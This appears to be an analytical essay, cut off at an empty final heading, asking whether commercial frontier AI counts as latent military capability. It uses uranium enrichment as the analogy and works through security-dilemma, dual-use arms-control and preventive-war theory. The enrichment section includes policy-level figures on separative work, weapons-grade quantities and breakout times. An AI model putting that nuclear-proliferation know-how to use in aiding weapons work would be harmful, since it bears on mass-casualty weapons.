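# Civilian frontier AI as latent military capability

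## What latent capability means, for uranium and for AI

Latent military capability is the military strength a state could draw from its civilian assets if it spent the time and money to convert them. Almost any industrial economy has some, since shipyards can build warships and fertiliser plants can make explosives. Scholars and governments have studied uranium enrichment far more closely than other cases. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and some neighbours of countries with such plants have reacted as if the weapon already existed. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them, can now be compared to enrichment because private companies build it mostly to sell to businesses and consumers, and armed forces can use it too.

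### Why a fuel plant is most of a bomb plant

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. These are isotopes, forms of the element that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in mass. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Most power reactors need fuel with between 3% and 5% uranium-235, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group. Uranium is considered highly enriched above 20% and weapons-grade at about 90%.

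Operators usually raise the concentration of uranium-235 with gas centrifuges. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), by the physicist John Holdren, describes rotors that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift to the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. The richer gas passes forward to the next machine, and the poorer gas passes back. Each centrifuge enriches the gas so little that operators chain hundreds or thousands of them together.

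How hard an enrichment job is depends on how much uranium goes in and how much sorting the machines must do. The uranium needed follows from simple conservation of mass. Write $x_f$, $x_p$ and $x_t$ for the fraction of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste, which engineers call the tails. Then each kilogram of product needs

$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_p - x_t}{x_f - x_t}$$

kilograms of feed. The sorting is called separative work, and its unit is the separative work unit, or SWU:

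$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_p) + T\,V(x_t) - F\,V(x_f), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

$P$, $T$ and $F$ are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms. The function $V$ measures how separated the two isotopes in a batch are. It is zero for an even mixture and grows as the batch approaches purity in either isotope. A batch's value is its mass times $V$, and separative work is the combined value of the product and tails minus the value of the feed.

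Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium at 0.7%, with tails at 0.3%, takes 0.897/0.004, or about 224 kilograms of feed, of which about 223 end up as tails. The value function $V$ is 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.89 for the feed, so the work comes to about 195 separative work units (SWU). The operator could also enrich the uranium in stages, stopping at reactor grade and again at higher levels, with the same tails throughout.

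| Enrichment reached | Uranium still in process (kg) | Work done so far (SWU) | Share of the work to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 224 | 0 | 0% |
| 4.5% (reactor fuel) | 21.4 | 135 | 69% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 176 | 91% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 190 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 | 195 | 100% |

A little over two thirds of the enrichment work is done by the time the uranium reaches reactor grade. Enrichment mostly means removing uranium-238, and by 4.5% the operator has already removed about 203 of the 223 kilograms that have to go, as the middle column shows. Every later stage handles much less material. The result does not depend much on the assumed tails. At 0.2% the share of work done at reactor grade is 71%, and at 0.4% it is 68%. Holdren, who uses 5% for reactor fuel and 93% for a bomb, gets 71% at reactor grade and 97% at 60%.

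The scale of civilian demand matters as much as the percentages. A large power reactor of 1,000 megawatts uses about 20,000 kilograms of 5% fuel a year. Enriching that fuel requires about 146,000 SWU, the annual output of some 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges. A simple gun-type bomb might need 50 kilograms of uranium at 93%, or about 10,000 SWU, and a more efficient implosion design about half that. On Holdren's figures, the centrifuges that supply one reactor could therefore enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 gun-type bombs or 30 implosion bombs a year.

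Reactor fuel cannot be used directly in a practical weapon, because at low enrichment the mass needed for an explosive chain reaction is too large. For this reason, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that fuel-grade uranium poses no proliferation threat. A neighbouring country can accept this and still worry about the enrichment plant, because the centrifuges could enrich the fuel further and part of the work of reaching weapons grade has already been done.

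### Capability, intention and time

Nuclear latency is having the materials, plants and skills to build a nuclear weapon without having built one. According to the glossary in Eisenstadt (2023), *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, latency exists "whether or not intent is present". A country can acquire it by accident, as a by-product of running power stations.

Hedging combines latent capability with intention. The standard definition comes from Ariel Levite's 2002 article *Never Say Never Again*, which set out to explain why the dozens of nuclear states forecast in the 1960s never appeared. *Never Say Never Again* defines hedging as a national strategy of maintaining, or appearing to maintain, "a viable option for the relatively rapid acquisition of nuclear weapons". The option relies on domestic technical capacity and would take from several weeks to a few years to use. Appearances matter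 because a state can get some of the benefit of a bomb by letting others believe it could build one soon. Levite thought this "latent" deterrent was the strategy's greatest appeal.

Breakout time is how long a state would need, once it decided to build a bomb, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one. Holdren's figures imply that the centrifuges that serve one large reactor could make 25 kilograms of 93% uranium in about 13 days from natural uranium, under 4 days from reactor fuel, and about 8 hours from 60% uranium. Starting from reactor fuel would use about 490 kilograms of it, some 2.5% of what the reactor burns in a year. These times are lower bounds, since they leave out rearranging the centrifuge chains and filling them with gas. Breakout time also excludes turning the uranium into a working weapon, which Eisenstadt counts separately. Holdren reports estimates that this last step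 would take Iran between a month and a year.

Calculations can determine a state's breakout time to within days, but they can't establish what the state intends. In *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, Bowen and Moran (2014) call hedging "nuclear latency with intent". Latency can result from what they call innocent progress towards the bomb, whereas hedging is deliberate. A hedging government is unlikely to announce it, especially if it has signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Bowen and Moran therefore propose inferring intent from the technical record, the account a government gives its own public, and its diplomacy. They admit that such judgments are subjective and may soon be out of date. Experts have disagreed even about Japan, which Levite took as the leading example of hedging.

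### The security dilemma and latent power

Intentions might matter less than one would hope in any case. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz used the term "security dilemma" for a problem that arises because no authority above states protects them. When one state takes steps to protect itself, it makes others less safe, and they respond. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis explained when the problem is severe and when states can escape it. He argued that cooperation is more likely when being cheated does little harm, when cooperating brings large benefits, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Glaser explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that Jervis's point was that states with compatible basic aims can still end up in an arms race or a war. This can happen without an aggressor, because each government prepares when it cannot be sure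 about the other.

A government that enriches uranium might sincerely want only electricity, and its neighbour might still have good reason to be afraid. Sincerity is hard to prove, and a later government with different intentions would still have the centrifuges.

John Mearsheimer, a theorist of great-power rivalry, uses the broader idea of "latent power", meaning the money, technology and people from which a state builds armed forces. He measures it largely by wealth and population, and distinguishes it from military power, the forces themselves, which he thinks is what ultimately counts between states. Any country that grows richer gains latent power, so treating every increase as a threat would mean treating economic growth as one. Nuclear latency is much narrower. It concerns particular machines and a particular weapon, and the enrichment work needed to get from one to the other can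 be stated in SWU.

Commercial AI falls somewhere between a growing economy and a centrifuge hall, and much of the argument over it is about where.

### What the AI companies are building

A frontier AI programme consists of compute, weights and talent. Compute is the chips and data centres on which developers train and run models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model and adapt it. Talent is the relatively few people who know how to turn chips and data into good weights. These assets correspond loosely to the plants, materials and skills of nuclear latency. The match is weakest for weights, because anyone who obtains a set can copy it at almost no cost, which is impossible with uranium.

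Developers use compute both to train AI models and to run them. In training, they run huge amounts of data through a model and adjust its weights until it performs well. When the model is run, which is called inference, the weights stay fixed and the model answers questions or carries out tasks. In *AI and International Security*, a paper published by OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report that the largest current models took more than ten billion times as much compute as the largest models of 2010. They also describe a change in autumn 2024, when developers showed that a model performs much better on hard problems if it uses more compute to reason before it answers.

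That second development matters for latency because tasks that are impossible for a model at low effort become possible when its operator gives it enough computing. An outsider who tests the model with little computing can therefore underrate it, and chips bought to serve paying customers set part of the limit on what a government could get out of the same weights. Pruet and colleagues list whether compute decides national strength as an open question. In February 2026 they judged that AI output had not yet changed the foundations of a nation's power, either because the models fell short or because nobody had found the right way to use them. An AI company has some interest in how governments answer the question, but the paper is cautious on this point.

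The sums are very large for a civilian industry. *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think-tank, puts that year's spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at some $670 billion, about 2% of American GDP (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Its worldwide figure for data centres, which includes spending by governments, is almost $1 trillion.

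Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 processor. The world total passed 15 million units by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The research group Epoch AI bases its data on financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales numbers are often not public. The data are good enough for estimating orders of magnitude and shares of the total.

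Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, mostly in chips of its own design. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. On an Epoch AI researcher's best guess, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation. A government that wanted to redirect compute to military use would therefore be dealing with cloud companies as well as AI developers.

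Compute is similarly concentrated by location. The United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, leaving about a fifth for all other countries, including China. A data centre that Microsoft runs in Europe counts as European in these figures but as American in figures for ownership. Single sites are now large enough to matter to national totals. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts. The cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, appears to have more computing power than all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined.

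Catching up in computing capacity takes years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany, though the first phase at Abilene took only 13. A rival that sees a gap opening therefore cannot close it within weeks, the timescale used in breakout calculations. It has to react early, to plans and building sites, when it knows least about what the computing will be used for.

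The same paper argues for a coalition of democracies on the grounds that if authoritarian states pull ahead in AI infrastructure, they will gain, among other things, the means to military dominance abroad. Most of this infrastructure is commercial, so the argument is an example of how people see military potential in a competitor's civilian data centres. An analyst in Beijing could make the same argument about the three quarters of that infrastructure on American soil, without supposing that American companies were lying about their customers.

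### Two questions about commercial AI

Whether commercial AI is latent military capability, beyond the trivial sense in which all wealth is, depends on how much time, money and further work it would take to convert it to military use. For uranium, there is a formula for this. AI has no agreed unit, so nobody can say that a commercial model is 69% of the way to a military one. The remaining work might be close to nothing, if an army can use the same weights for the same sort of office work, planning and coding that companies pay for, or it might be most of the job. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thought the military effect of AI depended mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared a force that cannot do so to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

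If commercial AI does turn out to be latent military capability, it is unclear whether rivals must treat it as a threat whatever its builders intend. The security dilemma suggests that good intentions would not be enough to reassure them. Mearsheimer's broader notion of latent power suggests that rivals could tolerate it, since states usually live with one another's economic growth without attacking. How alarming such potential is may depend on how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use, and on how widely the technology is built into both the economy and the armed forces.

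## Theory: why a civilian programme can look like a threat

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis argued that two variables explain a good part of why some rivals frighten each other much more than others do. The offence-defence balance is whether it is easier to take another state's territory or to hold one's own. Offence-defence differentiation is whether an outsider can tell forces for attack from forces for defence.

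If defence has the advantage, a state can protect itself without matching everything its neighbours buy, and it can safely wait to see what they do. If attack has the advantage, waiting is dangerous. Jervis counted nuclear weapons on the defensive side because the victim could destroy the attacker in return, even though nobody can defend against them. A country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike has no purely military reason to react quickly whenever its rival buys more arms.

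In his account, an advantage for defence only eases the security dilemma, whereas a clear difference between offensive and defensive forces "comes close to abolishing it". A state that wanted only safety could buy only defensive weapons, and others would recognise it as peaceful. Others would also notice an aggressor early, since building an invasion force takes time and is hard to hide.

The two variables combine into four cases. The most dangerous is the one in which attack has the advantage and nobody can tell it from defence. The safest is the one in which defence has the advantage and the two are easy to tell apart. If attack has the advantage but is easy to recognise, peaceful states at least get a warning. If defence has the advantage but looks just like attack, states remain suspicious of each other but can live with that more easily.

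Offensive and defensive weapons are often hard to tell apart in practice. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga joked that the difference depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. The French foreign minister concluded that the only test was what the country concerned intended. Jervis thought this too pessimistic, because forts cannot be used to invade, and most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

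He also cites a case that fits neither category well. In a 1903 memorandum, British army officers considered building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. They saw a British line as a defensive advantage for Britain and a Russian line as an offensive advantage for Russia. If both countries built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. The officers never considered that neither country might build. They apparently also didn't ask whether a railway was a military project at all, since it can carry grain as well as soldiers.

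### Civilian or military?

Before a rival can ask whether a capability is offensive or defensive, it has to ask whether the capability is military at all. Jervis's variables apply to military forces, and a centrifuge hall that makes reactor fuel or a warehouse full of chips is not yet a military force. The political scientist Tristan Volpe took up the question of whether a capability is military in 2019, in work on 3D printing in nuclear programmes.

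Volpe argued that a new technology can affect the security dilemma in two ways. It can change a country's capacity to produce weapons, by making production easier, faster or more secret. It can also change how much outsiders can learn about the country's motives. If the technology doesn't change capacity, it doesn't affect the dilemma, however obscure its purpose, because it gives rivals nothing new to fear. Once capacity has grown, the severity of the dilemma depends on how well outsiders can tell a civilian programme from a military one.

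3D printing could either reduce or increase what outsiders can learn about a factory's output. A factory with printers can switch from one part to another without new tools, so a visitor learns less from looking at the machines. But printers leave digital records, which a government with nothing to hide could use to show where its parts went. Volpe left open which effect would be stronger, since there was little evidence yet on either.

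In this account, partial ambiguity lets a government that secretly wants a bomb deny its purpose and delay its neighbours' reaction. It also harms governments that want only electricity, because their denials sound the same.

The term "dual-use" covers both of Volpe's effects and tends to blur them. It can refer to capacity, meaning that commercial AI would help an army, or to information, meaning that outsiders cannot see whether an army is using it. Either claim could be true without the other.

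### Distinguishability and integration

Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe note that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least some civilian value, and they use two properties of the technology to explain why some limits succeed.

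Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is pursuing civilian or military activities. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by a technology's physical characteristics, how far civilian and military development follow the same path, patterns of deployment, and the speed of conversion, since a slow conversion gives others time to notice. Warships are easy to distinguish because their guns and armour are visible and a merchant ship takes a lot of work to convert.

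Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Nuclear technology has enormous effects but low integration, because it does only a few jobs, in places mostly cut off from everything else. Aircraft have high integration because both armed forces and businesses use them for many purposes.

Each property creates a different obstacle to an agreement. States need more intrusive monitoring to catch cheating if civilian and military versions look alike, but monitoring reveals too much if the technology is widespread. Suppose two states agreed to ban armed drones, and inspectors visited a commercial drone factory. The inspectors could learn how the country would produce other military drones in a war, which parts of the factory to bomb, and how the manufacturer builds its power systems.

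| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites. Best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft, explosives. Agreements possible if inspections are limited or absent |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons, rockets before 1970. Agreements possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953. Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" |

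During the Cold War, space technology moved into the dead zone, where arms control tends to fail. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence had little trouble telling scientific ones from possible weapons. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both the armed forces and many businesses had come to depend on satellites. American and Soviet negotiators repeatedly failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans called civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space. Hostility alone cannot explain the failure, since the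 same two countries agreed in 1987 on missile limits with elaborate inspections.

Missiles and space rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. American proposals for a missile freeze in the mid-1960s failed, partly because Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites, and Moscow would not let inspectors visit both. Then the Soviets began putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and kept to their well-known launch pads. In the arms talks of the 1970s, the Americans stopped asking for inspections. A technology's position in the table therefore depends partly on choices about how to build and deploy it, and governments can consider what others will see when they make those choices.

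Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are as hard to tell apart as those of anything in the table, because the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or for a bomb. States still accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Vaynman and Volpe think low integration explains why. Inspectors in an enrichment plant learn almost nothing about tanks or submarines. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections for industrial espionage in the nuclear industry, but they raised no wider military concern. They also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

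Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They think military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, with any sign of a system's purpose buried in its code. They also expect AI to support so many other military and commercial activities that states will refuse to open it to inspection. If so, military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart for both uranium and AI, but the inspections that worked for uranium depended on it having few other uses. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that others could then respond only after the damage is done.

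The evidence for the theory is broad, but its application to AI is less secure. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. They rated the support for their theory as strong in 23 cases, moderate in one and neutral in five, and found no case against it. They did the rating themselves, and many of their judgments are debatable. Their sample also excludes technologies that only enable or produce weapons, including microprocessors. They say most of these would have fallen in the dead zone, but states had little to gain from limiting them anyway. AI as a general tool looks rather like the excluded technologies, so the forecast extends the theory beyond the cases that support it.

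The two properties alone do not determine what happens to a technology that is widespread in the economy but little used by armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe score chemical technology and modern biotechnology identically, as hard to distinguish, with low military and high civilian integration, but put them in different cells of the table. The Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification. Commercial AI belongs with these two cases only while companies use it far more than armies do.

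### Hickey's application to AI models

Vaynman and Volpe wrote only briefly about AI. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies their framework to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Alan Hickey worked at OpenAI when he wrote it, so he was assessing how threatening his own employer's products might look.

He splits the life of a model into the inputs to training, the resulting capabilities, the systems developers build around the model, and how they deploy it. He rates distinguishability high for hardware, medium for software, low to medium for compute, low for data, and very low for algorithms.

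The hardware with the high rating is military equipment that a model might control, not the chips it runs on. A missile has a fixed range, and changing its purpose is expensive and usually visible in testing and deployment. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American system that can intercept short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly against long-range ones. He reports that Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009, since it posed little obstacle to Russian missiles and was evidently aimed at Iran. A more general model would weaken this signal, because a system that predicts the path of medium-range missiles might also work for longer ranges, although the interceptors would still have to be changed.

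Algorithms are at the other end of the scale because outsiders can observe almost nothing about them. The broad principles are common knowledge, and developers keep the details secret. Hickey puts model weights in the same category. They fit into fairly small files, so someone could move or steal a model without leaving much trace.

Satellites and sensors can probably find a site that trains the largest models, because it uses a lot of electricity and water and gives off a lot of heat. They cannot show what the training is for, because the same chips can model the climate or simulate a war. Hickey thinks military and civilian uses are easier to tell apart in nuclear technology, where the boundaries between weapons and power are clear. Vaynman and Volpe rate it among the hardest technologies in which to make that distinction. Both views are partly right. Centrifuges look the same whatever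 they are making, but the enrichment of the uranium inside them can be measured, and enrichment to 90% has very few civilian explanations. Chips have no comparable property that reveals their use.

Hickey says that inputs (chips, data and algorithms) are the hardest part of the chain to identify as civilian or military, but also the least militarily threatening. They give a state only the latent capacity to produce a model. To gain military strength from them, it must train the model, adapt it, connect it to equipment, test it until it is reliable enough, and teach people to use it. Hickey also says that battlefield equipment often needs durability and security more than speed, and he expects armed forces to rely mostly on older types of chip. On this view, a worried rival can wait for clearer signs of military use.

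The argument works best for weapons, since a rival can watch for the missile or the aircraft. It is much weaker for military planning, intelligence analysis and scientific research. Hickey expects civilian and military models to be similar in research, and there may be no special hardware to watch for. He also does not discuss the risk that a rival that waits may be unable to catch up, because data centres take years to build.

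Hickey's conclusion would suit a company that buys chips in very large numbers, but his paper also gives a reason for concern. In July 2024 he thought that gains in civilian AI produced only small gains in military strength, because existing models were not reliable enough. If models began to drive scientific discovery, he expected engineering advances in weapons to follow. A state could then deploy a model for purely civilian reasons and still pose a significant threat to an adversary with only limited access to it. This comes close to saying that the builder's intent would no longer matter once models became capable enough.

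### What a rival can learn from a data centre

Bayes' rule shows how much an ambiguous observation should change a government's mind. Suppose a government is trying to work out whether a rival has a military AI programme ($M$) or only a civilian one ($C$), and it sees some piece of evidence ($E$). Its new estimate should be

$$P(M\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid M)\,P(M)}{P(E\mid M)\,P(M)+P(E\mid C)\,P(C)}$$

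$P(M)$ is the prior, the government's estimate before the evidence came in. Suppose it is 10%, and satellite images now show a very large data centre. The probability of building one is perhaps 95% for a country with a military programme and perhaps 90% for a country with only commercial ambitions. The new estimate is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.81), or about 10.5%, so the government has learned almost nothing.

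Now suppose it finds something nine times as likely under a military programme (45%) as under a civilian one (5%). Its estimate rises from 10% to 50%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any prior.

| Estimate beforehand | After seeing the data centre | After a sign nine times likelier under a military programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (a close ally) | 1.1% | 8.3% |
| 10% (a wary competitor) | 10.5% | 50% |
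| 50% (a hostile rival) | 51.4% | 90% |

All three observers saw the same building, and their estimates are still about as far apart as before. Seeing many more data centres would not help much. It would take 41 data centres, each providing independent evidence, to move the estimate as far as the single strong sign does. But the evidence would not be independent, because a company with paying customers builds its tenth data centre for the same reason as its first.

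Jervis writes that states have found it more alarming when a rival develops transport facilities with no commercial value, because only a military purpose could explain them. A data centre full of paying customers has an obvious commercial explanation, but a model adapted with satellite photographs of missile launchers would have a much weaker one. Hickey notes that the data a developer uses to adapt a model reveals more than the general data it was first trained on. However, a government hiding a military programme would also want an obvious commercial explanation.

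When the evidence is this weak, a government's conclusion depends mainly on its prior belief, which comes mostly from politics: past wars, alliances, ideology and what leaders say about each other. That belief can also shift without new evidence about the technology. Lupovici (2021), in *The dual-use security dilemma and the social construction of insecurity*, argues that people use claims of insecurity to win support for measures against an opponent with dual-use technology. The opponent's response then adds to the insecurity, and the cycle repeats. By Bayes' rule, ambiguous evidence cannot correct a mistaken suspicion any better than it can confirm a correct one, so a government that wrongly puts the chance of a threat at 50% will keep it there.

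What the government should do depends on the costs and losses involved as well as the probability that the programme is military. A response that costs $C_r$ and would avoid a loss $L$ if the programme is military is worthwhile when $P(M\mid E) \times L > C_r$. At a probability of 10.5%, the loss has to be about 9.5 times the cost of the response. At 1.1% it has to be about 95 times the cost, and at 51.4% only about twice. The cost includes new equipment, but Jervis thought the main costs of reacting quickly and severely were the lost benefits of cooperation and a higher risk of needless arms races and wars.

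A government can therefore think a military programme unlikely and still be right to respond, if the potential loss is bad enough. Jervis thought this fear of being cheated drives the security dilemma most strongly. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe on its island and could wait for an adversary to make its intentions clear, while Austria, with strong neighbours on several sides, could not. A secure ability to retaliate puts nuclear powers closer to Britain's position. AI would move them towards Austria's if it made their retaliatory forces easier to find. Hickey mentions a model that can detect the movements of mobile nuclear launchers as the sort of capability a state might want to keep secret.

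### Capabilities against intentions

All of this assumes that intentions matter and that states can learn something about them from evidence. Mearsheimer doubts they can learn enough. He argues that states can never be certain what others intend, because intentions exist in leaders' minds and can change quickly, whereas states can observe each other's armed forces. A prudent state should therefore worry about what a rival could do.

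The argument that intentions can change is hard to answer. Jervis, who was much more hopeful about cooperation, also held that leaders cannot bind their successors, and that even perfect inspections could not rule out aggressive intentions later. They could only relieve immediate worries and give some warning. The Bayes example concerns only what a rival is doing now.

Uncertainty about intentions comes in degrees, and a 1% chance that a state is hostile is very different from a 50% chance. Canada doesn't fear American data centres as much as China does, though neither can be certain of American intentions. Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory, developed in the 1980s, explains the difference. Walt argues that states ally against the state that threatens them most, which need not be the most powerful one. In his theory, threat depends on overall power, distance, offensive capability, and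 how aggressive others believe the state to be. A large AI industry adds to a country's overall power, and to its offensive capability if the armed forces can use it. Whether other states find this threatening also depends on distance and perceived intentions.

Jervis gives an example that supports Walt. A state that sees another as a likely ally will welcome an increase in its power, as Britain and France welcomed each other's arms after Hitler came to power. Those were actual weapons, which should worry a neighbour far more than a civilian industry does. Mearsheimer could reply that the two countries were reassured only because they both feared Germany more, and only for as long as they had a common enemy. The case doesn't clearly refute him, but it shows that reactions to the same equipment can range from relief to alarm, which a theory based only on capabilities can't explain without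 considering politics.

Judging a rival by its intentions can also be dangerous. In the 1930s the British government thought Hitler wanted to settle limited grievances, and Jervis says its policy "helped destroy Europe". France made roughly the opposite mistake in the 1920s, when it took a hard line with a much weaker Germany and may have increased hostility. A state that looks only at capabilities will repeat the French mistake fairly often, but trusting its reading of intentions instead will sometimes lead it to repeat the British one.

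States do not automatically treat one another's industries as threats, and on Walt's account they have good reason not to. It is therefore too strong to claim that rivals must treat commercial AI as a threat whatever its builder intends. But the builder's actual intentions have little direct effect, because a rival responds to what it believes, and an honest commercial data centre gives it almost no reason to change its mind. Honest intentions help only where political relations are already good enough for others to believe them.

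With AI it is also unclear whose intentions count. Governments usually own or closely control enrichment plants, whereas the developer of a frontier model is typically a private company, which may be sincere in promising peaceful use. Hickey treats such rules as a way to keep civilian and military use apart, but notes that they lose their force once a developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then remove the safety measures. A rival government has a more basic reason to discount a company's promises, because they do not bind the state in which it operates. That state might buy the model, demand access to it, or change the law.

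## Theory: when a rival's growing potential invites attack

A government's most drastic response to a rival's potential is to attack before it turns into strength. Such an attack is called preventive, whereas a pre-emptive attack tries to forestall an assault that looks imminent. Preventive war is an expensive way to deal with a power station or a data centre, and theorists have asked why the two governments would not strike a bargain instead.

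### A promise that nobody can enforce

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value. Suppose a country would win a war over some territory 30% of the time, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of the territory's value. The country can expect 0.2 from the war and its opponent 0.6. Any peaceful split that gives the country between 0.2 and 0.4 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon therefore asked why governments fail to agree on such a split. They might disagree about who would win, and each has a motive to bluff. The commitment problem is another reason, and it applies even when they agree on all the facts.

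A rising state and its rival might both welcome a promise that the rising state will not use its future strength to demand more. But nothing will force the rising state to keep that promise once it is stronger. Its rival knows this in advance and may choose to fight while its chances are still good, even though neither side has misjudged anything. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several apparently different causes of war share this mechanism, and that a large and rapid shift in power triggers it. If the shift is slow, the two sides can adjust their bargain a little at a time, and each adjustment does less harm than a war would.

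### How likely must conversion be?

A two-period model shows how much the riser's intentions matter. In each period the two states divide something worth 1. The riser would win a war in the first period with probability $p$. With probability $q$ it converts its civilian potential into military strength, which raises its chance of winning in the second period to $p + D$. The winner of a war in the first period takes the whole prize in both periods. The cost of fighting is initially set to zero.

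If the declining state fights now, it expects $1-p$ in each period, or $2-2p$ in total. If it waits, the most the riser can offer is the entire first-period prize. In the second period the riser takes the share that its strength would win, which leaves the declining state $1-p-qD$ on average. Fighting is better only if

$$2-2p > 2-p-qD, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad qD > p.$$

If the declining state waits, it can get at most $p$ more in the first period than it would expect from a war, and it loses $qD$ in the second. With $p = 0.3$ and $D = 0.5$, it fights only if it thinks conversion is more than 60% likely.

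Two additions make the model more realistic. War has a cost $c$, measured in the same units as the prize. The second period may also matter more than the first, so let it be worth $w$ times as much. The condition becomes $wqD > p + c$.

| Shift in the riser's chance of winning ($D$) | Equal periods, no war costs | Equal periods, war costs 0.1 | Second period worth five times the first, no war costs |
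|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | never fights | never fights | 30% |
| 0.4 | 75% | never fights | 15% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 80% | 12% |
| 0.7 (certain victory) | 43% | 57% | 9% |

The percentages are the values that $q$ has to exceed when $p$ is 0.3. In the middle of the table, the decision depends on $q$, which reflects the riser's intentions. Those intentions stop mattering in three situations. If the shift is small, the declining state tolerates the programme whatever it suspects. If conversion looks certain, the declining state has no doubt about intentions left to weigh. And if the shift is very large or will last a long time, the threshold is so low that few rivals could trust the riser enough to stay below it. A rival can easily reach 9% suspicion, and as the previous section showed, seeing a genuinely commercial data centre does almost nothing to remove it.

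Still, $q$ is the rival's estimate, and it covers the present government's plans, what later governments might do, and whether conversion would work at all.

The model assumes that the riser starts out weaker. That is an odd fit for AI, since the country with most of the compute is the United States, which was already strong. If the two periods are worth the same, a riser that already has an even chance of winning can always offer enough to prevent a war, because its chance cannot rise by more than 0.5. A declining rival would attack the United States only if it expected the consequences to last. With $p = 0.5$, $D = 0.3$ and a second period worth five times the first, the threshold is 33%.

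The declining state might instead try to wreck the programme without fighting a war over the whole dispute. The attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and costs $k$, including the risk of retaliation. Leaving aside any concession the riser might make to prevent it, the attempt is worthwhile if $s \times qD > k$. With equal periods, $D = 0.5$ and an even chance of success, a cost of 0.15 puts the threshold for $q$ back at 60%. A cost of 0.02 lowers it to 8%, so the builder's intentions matter less when the cost of sabotage is low. Karl Mueller makes a similar argument about AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He writes that if an attack has a low cost, there is little reason not to try it even when it will probably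 fail.

### Waiting and watching

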